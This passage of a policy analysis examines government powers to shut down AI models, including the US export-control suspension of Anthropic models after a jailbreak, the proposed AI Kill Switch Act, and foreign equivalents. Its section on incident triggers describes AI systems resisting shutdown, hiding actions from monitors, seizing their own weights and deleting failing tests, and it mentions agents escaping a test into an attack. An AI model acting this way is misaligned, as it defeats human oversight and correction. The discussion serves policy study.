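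| Permitted measures | A licence requirement covering every foreign user, in the US or abroad |
| Duration | "Until further notice" |
| Review | No independent review beforehand; Anthropic could apply for a licence, and anyone harmed could try the courts |
| Restart condition | No published standard; officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their concerns |

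The order's clearest strength was its speed. Less than five hours passed between the letter and the shutdown, and no legislature had to meet. If the danger had been as grave as Sacks believed, that speed would have been very valuable.

The measures were less well designed. Officials tried persuasion first, as Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid recommends, but they went from a phone call to a worldwide licence requirement in one day. An intermediate step might have required Anthropic to block the reported technique, and to refuse a wider range of coding requests until it could block the technique precisely. Anthropic might have refused that too, but the demand would have been much easier for the government to defend.

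Mythos 5 returned first, even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, because Anthropic could limit it to a small group of approved American organisations. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the letter of June 26 did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. This order makes sense if the concern was who could use the technology. Controlling who had access was also a workable alternative to a complete shutdown, at least for a product with about 200 customers.

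Four members of the House, including Ted Lieu, sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 in a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence the Commerce Department had, whether other models had the same capability, what would justify restoring access and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the export statute requires before the government identifies an emerging technology for control.

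Kessler testified that BIS had not put the letter through an interagency review and didn't need to, because "is informed" letters follow a different procedure from licence decisions, on which the State, Defense and Energy departments have a say. So switching the models off needed approval from fewer agencies than licensing a single foreign customer might have. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy in private letters to individual companies.

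### What Anthropic agreed to

In his letter withdrawing the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, according to DW. In a public statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong users. He didn't say how low that risk had to be.

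Anthropic's main technical concession in the settlement was a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. Because of the classifier, users now also have more of their harmless requests blocked during ordinary programming.

The company also announced four commitments, some of which extend work it was already doing. It will give government evaluators early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff to help them test the safeguards. It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its fixes for testing. It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing. It will also work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry. Most of these commitments appear to rest only on the company's word and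 its wish to avoid another letter.

A jailbreak severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies could do more to prevent a repeat. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone could discover it. If government and industry agreed on a score that justified a shutdown, developers could finally check in advance whether a jailbreak would trigger one.

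The June jailbreak shows why agreeing on a scale will be hard. By Anthropic's account, it would score low on the first two measures, since other models could do the same things and the technique worked only narrowly. But it was apparently a simple request, so it might score high on the other two. The scale therefore needs a rule for combining the scores, and companies that sell models have a reason to prefer a lenient rule.

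### The next company in line

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when the government acted against its rival. On June 26, OpenAI said it would first preview the model to selected partners whom the government had approved, then release it more widely in the following weeks. The administration had requested this without issuing a public order. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

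Altman's objection separates the power to test a model before release from the power to approve its customers one by one. When a government tests a model, it judges the product and can apply the same test to every company. Approving customers lets it decide which businesses get a better tool first, and a firm left off the list may never learn why.

The request followed an executive order of June 2, which set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers would give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Officials and developers would also choose "trusted partners" for early access. According to S&P Global, a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, and Kessler answered that developers had now seen that BIS could restrict the spread of their models if they stayed out of the arrangement. This gives BIS something like a "benign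 big gun", a severe sanction that encourages cooperation even when it is rarely used, and makes the arrangement less voluntary than its text suggests.

### Other general powers, and the law by December 2026

American officials have several other broad powers that might apply to an AI developer, but none is well suited to a shutdown. BIS could add a type of model to its public list of controlled technologies instead of writing to one company. The Biden administration created a category for model weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule. Such a category would have covered the weights, not ordinary use of a hosted model.

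The emergency economic powers statute covers a wider range of dealings with foreigners, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the statute bars controls on "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers. A 2019 executive order on information technology, issued under the same statute, targeted imports from foreign adversaries rather than American exports.

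The Defense Production Act of 1950 is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them stop. It lets the president require a business to put defence orders ahead of its other work, which could in theory take computing power away from a commercial model. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report their largest training runs and safety test results, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. There is no public record of a president using the act to shut down a model. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in March 2026 didn't shut one down either. The June letter seems to be the only time any of these general powers has been used to do so.

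In November 2026 BIS issued a new rule on remote access, but it concerns chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to foreign data centres that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule departs from BIS's long-standing advice that providing computing capacity falls outside the export rules. It also notes that BIS had itself pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which is still not law. A court that upheld the rule might be more receptive to controls on hosted models, but it could also ask why BIS wrote a rule for chips and only a letter for Fable 5.

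The same rule formally abolished the category for model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A second order like June's would therefore probably have to be another private letter, and the company receiving it would still have no court ruling on whether such a letter is lawful.

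## What would purpose-built shutdown laws allow?

The June order rested on a private letter under a law that Congress had written for exports. A purpose-built law could settle in advance what triggers the power, who holds it and how to appeal its use. The most detailed attempt so far is the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026 as H.R. 9917. It would require large AI companies to maintain a shutdown capability, and give the Secretary of Homeland Security a standing emergency power to order them to use it.

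### Which companies and models it covers

The bill covers AI systems whose development took computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It imposes duties on companies that operate such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offer it to outsiders through a hosted service or something similar. The duties apply only if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

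These conditions could also cover a software company that builds on someone else's model, if it earns enough from the product. A developer that only publishes a model's weights probably wouldn't be covered, since it doesn't host the model and may earn little from it.

The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, so it can miss the newest models, which are the most capable. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If the $500 million must come from a single model, Anthropic would have had no duties over Fable 5 until January 2027 at the earliest. A court might instead count the revenue from all of a company's large models together, in which case Anthropic could qualify through its older ones.

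It's also unclear whether the bill covers unreleased models. It defines a covered system only by the cost of the computing, and the requirement to offer the system to outsiders appears in the test for companies. A developer that qualifies through a public model might therefore need a switch for its unreleased ones too. But the more natural reading is that the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes it that way. On that reading, a developer could use its most capable model for its own research for a year without any legal duty to be able to stop it.

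The Secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and then every year. These updates could close both gaps or widen them.

### What companies would have to build

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would write the detailed rules within 90 days. Voluntary standards for carrying out a shutdown would follow within 180 days, so companies might have to build these controls before the government published the standards.

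According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the government's tools would range from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown. Under the bill's text, however, the Secretary need only *consider* requiring companies to be able to slow a system, disable one capability or move customers to a backup. If the final rules left these measures out, the Secretary could still order a slowdown, but the company might have no way to carry it out.

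The list of required capabilities doesn't mention training. An order to shut down a system might extend to a training run, but a company could argue that it covers only systems in use. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have explicitly required developers of the largest models to be able to halt training and shut down every copy of a model under their control. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off a customer's work.

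Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*). He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous in some settings. The federal bill's $100 million threshold is open to the same criticism. California's later law, SB 53, has no shutdown requirement.

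The federal bill doesn't require companies to rehearse a shutdown, and it requires officials to inspect the result only after a shutdown order. It also excuses a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. The drafters probably had small errors in mind, but the clause isn't limited to them. If a software fault made a company's shutdown switch fail in an emergency, the company could argue that it had broken no rule as long as it repaired the switch within those 30 days.

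### When the government could act

The Secretary could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
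- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by altering its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Only one of these requires actual harm, so the Secretary wouldn't have to wait for a disaster. A model that hid its actions from a monitor would be enough. The trigger may even be too loose, since the definition of an unintended goal has no minimum severity. An AI agent that is asked to fix a faulty program, but instead deletes the test that reveals the fault, is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and agents misbehave in this way fairly often. The main protection against an overreaction would be the requirement that the order be proportionate.

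The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws, and companies would do less of it if each alarming result could lead to a shutdown order. But the break-in at Hugging Face began in a test, and Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event wouldn't appear to trigger the new power. The government could argue that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place in a controlled environment, which OpenAI's agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion still applies.

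The June jailbreak doesn't fit the definition either. Officials feared what attackers might do with Fable 5, but a way past a model's safeguards is not in itself a covered incident, and nobody had reported deaths or large losses. Lieu's office still presented the bill as an answer to both cases. One supporter, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would let the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the bill allows an order only after an incident has happened, and it uses the words "credible risk" only in the passage on what companies might have to build.

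So the emergency power might not have applied to either of the events that inspired it. Congress would have to change the text to fix this, because the Secretary's power to update definitions by regulation doesn't extend to incidents.

The reporting deadline is also long for an emergency law. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, while the Hugging Face attack lasted about two days. The Secretary could subpoena documents and open an investigation sooner, but would first need a reason to look at that company.

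### The order and the appeal

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither of them could block an order. The Secretary would have no duty to issue an order, however serious the incident.

The company would have to carry out the order. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify its compliance. Preserving the records for investigators is a strength of the bill.

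An order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, which leaves out the harm the shutdown itself might do. The Secretary must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but the clause on emergency orders doesn't repeat the requirement. A sensible Secretary would think about hospitals anyway, but a company asking a court to overturn an order because it had endangered patients would have less support in the text.

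The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that used its full 48 hours could wait a week for an answer from the official who gave the order, and might never receive reasons. Counting silence as a refusal at least prevents the Secretary from stalling.

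Within 60 days of the order, the company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it, without waiting for the Secretary's answer. The bill sets no deadline for a ruling, though federal courts can usually suspend an agency's order while they consider a case. This is a clearer route than Anthropic had in June, but only the company can use it. A customer like Legion would still have to find another legal basis for a challenge.

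Congress would receive a report on every order, but the bill sets no deadline for it and doesn't require the Secretary to publish it. Nonpublic information from the company would be exempt from freedom of information laws. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report might describe how to repeat an attack. But the public could know as little about the evidence as it did in June.

An order would also have no expiry clause or restart condition, so it would last until the Secretary withdrew it or a court overturned it. Congress considers time limits for much milder measures. Under the proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, an Energy Department programme for testing advanced AI would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to LegisLetter's summary.

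### Is $20 million a day enough?

A company that violated the AI Kill Switch Act could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. In May 2026 Anthropic said its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, which is about $129 million a day. The larger penalty would be about 16 percent of that.

| Annual revenue | Revenue per day | $20 million as a share of daily revenue |
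|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.4 million | 1,460% |
| $5 billion | $13.7 million | 146% |
| $47 billion | $129 million | 16% |

The penalty would thus be ruinous for the smallest company under the bill and bearable for one of the largest. If the Secretary ordered a company of Anthropic's size to stop its whole service, and the fine were the only consequence of refusing, the company would lose less money by refusing unless the shutdown saved it computing and other costs worth more than 84 percent of its revenue. But if the order covered a single model that brought in less than 16 percent of the company's revenue, the fine would exceed everything the model earned.

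A company would have reasons to obey besides the fine. The Secretary could refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to enforce the order. Executives who defied the court would risk punishment for contempt. Customers and investors might also leave a company that kept a dangerous system running. These pressures probably matter more than the fine, which the Secretary could impose only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

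A penalty tied to revenue would treat companies of different sizes more evenly. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 percent of their annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $47 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $1.41 billion, equal to 70 days of the maximum American penalty.

### Three other designs

The table compares a Senate bill from Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, an amendment from British Labour MP Alex Sobel, and Article 93 of the EU's AI Act.

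| | Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act | Sobel's amendment to the UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The company's judgement | An AI security or operational emergency | Where "necessary and appropriate" |
| Holder | The company | A senior minister, if regulations grant the power | The European Commission |
| Measures | Use of a mandatory emergency shut-off | Shutting down a data centre or an AI system running in one | Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a general-purpose model |
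| Challenge | None needed, since no official gives an order | High Court | EU courts |
| Restart condition | The company's judgement | Mitigation measures and incident monitoring | None stated |
| Status in December 2026 | Not passed; one senator blocked a fast-track request | Not adopted; the government opposes a kill switch | In force, with the Commission able to enforce it since August |

Kennedy's bill would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but A News reports that the company, not the government, would decide whether to use it. This would protect developers from officials who might want to punish them. However, it would not make an unwilling company shut a model down. OpenAI could already have ended the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, so requiring a switch would probably not have changed what its staff did.

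Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. He argued that an open-ended mandate could reach AI throughout the economy, and asked, "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the dangers first, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy's Bill To Mandate AI 'Kill Switches'* reports that Kennedy called his own bill imperfect but necessary.

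Paul's objection has less force against the House bill, because a clinic's prescription software would fall far below its thresholds. But the software might run on a model that meets them, and would then stop working if someone shut that model down. The doctor wouldn't have to build a kill switch, but would need a backup for the software.

### Britain: the data centre as the switch

ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* shows that the proposal would have let regulations give a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down either AI systems or the data centres that house them. Data centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. After an incident, they would have had to take mitigation measures and set up monitoring before resuming operations. The American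 bill has no such drills or restart condition.

An order to a data centre can stop AI systems that an order to a developer can't, such as a stolen model, an openly released one, or a foreign company's system running on British machines. It can also interrupt unrelated work in the same building. Under the proposal, the government would have had to give operators as much notice as possible so that they could go to the High Court, though in a fast-moving emergency they might have received no useful notice.

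Eleven MPs, including members of both main parties, supported the amendment, but the government didn't, and the bill went to the House of Lords without it. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a similar power there. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that he called it a "vital safety net", for use only as a last resort. The government rejected this too. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), relaying a BBC report, says the main reason was that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere. In a statement quoted in Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the government said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off".

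The government's argument holds for a model on American servers that attacks British hospitals, because British officials could block some of the traffic but couldn't stop the model. The argument is much weaker when the servers are in Britain. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI and supported Sobel's amendment, had that case in mind when he argued that a country isn't sovereign over AI "if it can't pull the plug" on its own soil. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, reports that some in the technology industry want the government to go further than a switch and think British firms also need to depend less on foreign technology.

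Even without the amendment, British ministers could probably close a data centre through emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act. But they avoided using that Act even during the pandemic, and it doesn't require anyone to install a shutdown switch or practise using it beforehand.

In October the government sought better information. It announced on October 12 that it would look at how to identify and report near misses as well as incidents, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later it tabled its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to understand AI cyber incidents and prevent them from recurring. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objects that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect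 AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

Late detection caused far more delay than slow decisions in the Hugging Face case, so starting with a duty to share information is defensible. The suspicious activity that OpenAI's staff noticed in June is the kind of near miss it might reveal. But officials who learn of a danger in time still need a way to act on it. The bill had reached its report stage in the Lords by late September, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, and doesn't appear to have become law yet.

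### The European Union: a recall power already in force

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act is the only measure in the table that a government can use today. It lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. "Withdraw" means keeping a product from reaching new users, while "recall" includes disabling it for existing users. These measures are called "requests", but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to the 3 percent of turnover described above.

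The article suits a slow dispute better than an emergency. Before making a request, the Commission may hold what the Act calls a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and it can make any resulting promises legally binding. These steps resemble the lower levels of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, with a recall at the top. But the article has no timetable for urgent cases, no expiry clause and no restart condition. It also covers only the European market, so a developer could comply by blocking European users while still running the model elsewhere. There is no public sign that the Commission has ordered a recall.

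Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission take a model off the market, a power that critics of kill switches sometimes overlook. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, for example, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot praises the EU for relying on continuous testing and monitoring, and cites Article 55, which contains no "red button".

### What China's rules allow

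China can suspend AI services under rules that it wrote mainly to control content and protect users. Its measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, let officials order a company to suspend a service if the company has committed a serious violation or refuses to correct a lesser one. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other agencies block it. Companies that discover illegal content must also stop generating it and report it.

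These measures apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they don't cover a model that a company uses for its own research. The American bill may not cover such a model either. In a major public security emergency, China's Cybersecurity Law also lets the authorities restrict network communications in a particular area, with the approval of the State Council, the country's cabinet. This could cut off a dangerous system, but it would also cut off everyone else in the area. Loss of control over an AI system is not a trigger under either Chinese law.

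Chinese officials may have less need for a detailed statute, because they can pressure companies in other ways and courts rarely block them. Vietnam and South Korea have written stop powers into their AI laws. In South Korea, the Minister of Science and ICT can investigate a violation of the AI Basic Act and order the company to stop or correct it.

### The dispute over design

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act argue that it fills a gap in both technology and law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which backs the bill, says no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems when something goes wrong. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The figure doesn't show that voters want the government to control that capability, and Kennedy's bill would also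 meet their demand.

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network makes a commercial argument for the bill. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he says, and he expects developers that can stop their agents to release them sooner and in riskier markets. This may persuade companies to accept the bill, but it also describes moral hazard. If developers take more risks because they can stop their agents, the overall effect on safety depends on how much more risk they take and whether the shutdown mechanisms work.

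The ThoughtSpot executive thinks a single switch would not suit a large business, which may run thousands of models, agents and outside services. Shutting them all down because one agent misbehaves could do more harm than the agent. He would rather companies track what each agent can reach and be able to revoke each agent's access separately. This is good advice for the customers of AI companies, and it fits the House bill better than he suggests, since the capabilities the bill would require include suspending a single account. His company sells data and AI software, so it has an interest in how businesses manage these systems.

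The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (July 2026) described a scenario in which an AI has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers. The article treats such scenarios as science fiction. If one did occur, the House bill would be little help by then, because it relies on the company to carry out the order and the company would have lost access. Sobel's amendment would help more, since a data centre's operator might still be able to cut the power.

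In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers want kill switches while it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The House bill is fairly clear about who decides, since it names one official and two others to consult. It is vaguer about what an order would stop, because it doesn't settle whether training runs and unreleased models count. It is weakest on when the Secretary may act, because a trivial act of disobedience by a chatbot could qualify as an incident, while a real attack that began in a test might not.

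### The American bills in December 2026

In mid-September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of the three main AI bills in the Senate: Kennedy's, Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence, and Josh Hawley's safety bill. Paul's objection didn't formally end Kennedy's bill, but the bill would now have to go through the ordinary procedure.

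The House bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. Lieu is also drafting a bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, which could provide some of the information that the kill switch bill assumes the Secretary will have.

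The bill's prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post and that Moran will be one of three chairs of a new AI safety caucus. It also reports that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. Such a power could apply before any incident, unlike the House bill's emergency power.

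Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 votes, so at least four Republicans would have to support the bill. President Trump could still veto it.

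## How can a shutdown power itself do harm?

Anyone who can shut down a dangerous AI system can usually shut down a harmless one too. An official might do it to punish a critic, and a hacker might do it by forging the official's order. Even a justified shutdown hurts people who rely on the system, and a law that provides for an off switch may make companies less careful.

### Political misuse: the Pentagon and Anthropic

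American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two bans, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

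Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and barred anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Several agencies cut off access that day, before the Pentagon had written down its reasons. Anthropic (2026) told an appeals court that it didn't receive the written determination until March 19, ten days after it sued.

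Emil Michael, the official who was also negotiating the contract, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and he counted the company's "increasingly hostile" comments in the press against it. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes a better case for the government, arguing that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

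Anthropic answered that it can't alter or shut down Claude once it is running on Pentagon systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government offered no evidence against this and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it.

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. Congress passed the first law in 2010 to keep malicious code and counterfeit parts out of military systems. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that Hegseth had misused it, because it covers covert sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law required Hegseth to determine that milder measures wouldn't work, but nothing in the record indicated that anyone had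 considered them. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, passed in 2018. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fears and had "no quarrel" with the California ruling. The majority held that the 2018 law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law doesn't reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

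The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own work, including work by contractors, but doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The request was still pending in late November.

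### What the dispute shows about borrowed powers

Anthropic's supply chain designation shows how far a security power can be extended beyond its original purpose, though it didn't switch Claude off for the public. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the court's majority read "otherwise manipulate" in the 2018 law to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Anthropic objects that a law aimed at hostile foreigners now "presumptively reaches every government contractor".

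The judges' worry about unpredictable software could also apply to any AI company, and if a trigger fits every company, an official can choose which one to punish. At the hearing in May, one judge described the technology as "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But in the Californian case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models.

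The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar weakness, since even trivial misbehaviour could count as an incident. An official with a grudge could probably find a minor example at most large developers and use it to justify an order. Because the Act requires orders to be proportionate, the company could challenge the order in court, but it might not get a quick remedy. Judge Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. The Washington court refused to do so in April, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

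Misuse can also make real dangers harder to find. Thirty-eight people working in AI told Judge Lin that the Pentagon's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. A minister with a shutdown power depends on developers to report problems, and developers may say less if they have seen the government punish a company for describing what its model can't safely do.

The best reply is that officials can misuse old laws whether or not Congress passes a new one. Hegseth had no shutdown law in March, and the Commerce Department had none in June, when it had to "awkwardly use an export law", as Rep. Ted Lieu's office put it. A statute written for AI could at least give judges a definite standard. But unless Congress also restricted the older powers, an official who failed to meet that standard could use them instead.

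### What stops when a model goes dark

When a developer withdraws a model, every product that sends requests to it stops working or has to switch to another model. A customer service system may stop answering, and an agent that has paid half of a company's invoices may leave the rest unpaid. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that such workflows "could be disrupted overnight". Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller firms to suffer most because they are more likely to depend on a single model.

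Federal agencies experienced some of this disruption after Trump's February order. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. On March 2, three days after the order, health department staff received instructions to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The Pentagon, which supposedly faced the greatest danger from Claude, got up to six months to replace it.

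A shutdown can also deprive people of tools they need to defend against an attack. The June order cut off defenders' access to Mythos 5 but couldn't stop attackers from using stolen or openly released models. In a cyber emergency, officials would therefore have to ask whether a model was doing more to cause the damage or to repair it.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is a better guide to what a large outage would cost than the June suspension, since Fable 5 had been public for only three days when it was suspended and Anthropic's other models kept running. A faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, an insurance firm that studies cloud failures, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Health care lost the most, about $1.9 billion, and some hospitals postponed operations.

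Withdrawing a model would probably do less damage per day than the CrowdStrike failure did. Technicians had to repair many of the affected computers one at a time, while a developer can turn a model back on centrally. Few hospitals depend on a language model as completely as they depend on their computers. But most companies recovered from the CrowdStrike failure within days, while the June order lasted nineteen days.

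These harms are a reason to limit a shutdown rather than rule it out. An attack by an AI system could also close hospitals, and officials could not end it by withdrawing an order, as they can with a shutdown. Officials can reduce the harm by stopping one model version instead of a developer's whole service, and customers can reduce it by keeping a second supplier. Neither precaution helps much if the same fault affects several suppliers at once.

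### A switch that others can reach

A shutdown control becomes more valuable to an attacker as more people depend on the system it can shut down. A criminal could demand a ransom for leaving a model running, and a hostile state could switch it off during a war. An insider might not need to hack anything. For example, a dismissed engineer whose access the company forgot to cancel could do the same damage as a foreign intelligence service.

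Emergency controls are especially exposed to misuse because their designers want them to work quickly. In August 2023, saboteurs in north-western Poland halted more than 20 trains by broadcasting the railway's emergency stop signal over the radio. The trains' equipment could not check who had sent it. Stronger authentication would have prevented this, but every check adds a step that may fail in a real emergency.

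Attackers can also impersonate the person who gives the shutdown order. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who forged emergency requests from the police. A company facing a fine of $20 million a day might likewise obey a forged shutdown order before checking it. Someone could also obtain a genuine order by provoking a model into misbehaving and then reporting the misbehavior.

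Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* describes how backers of a 2010 plan for an "internet kill switch" abandoned it, partly out of concern that such concentrated control might threaten free speech and create a single point of failure.

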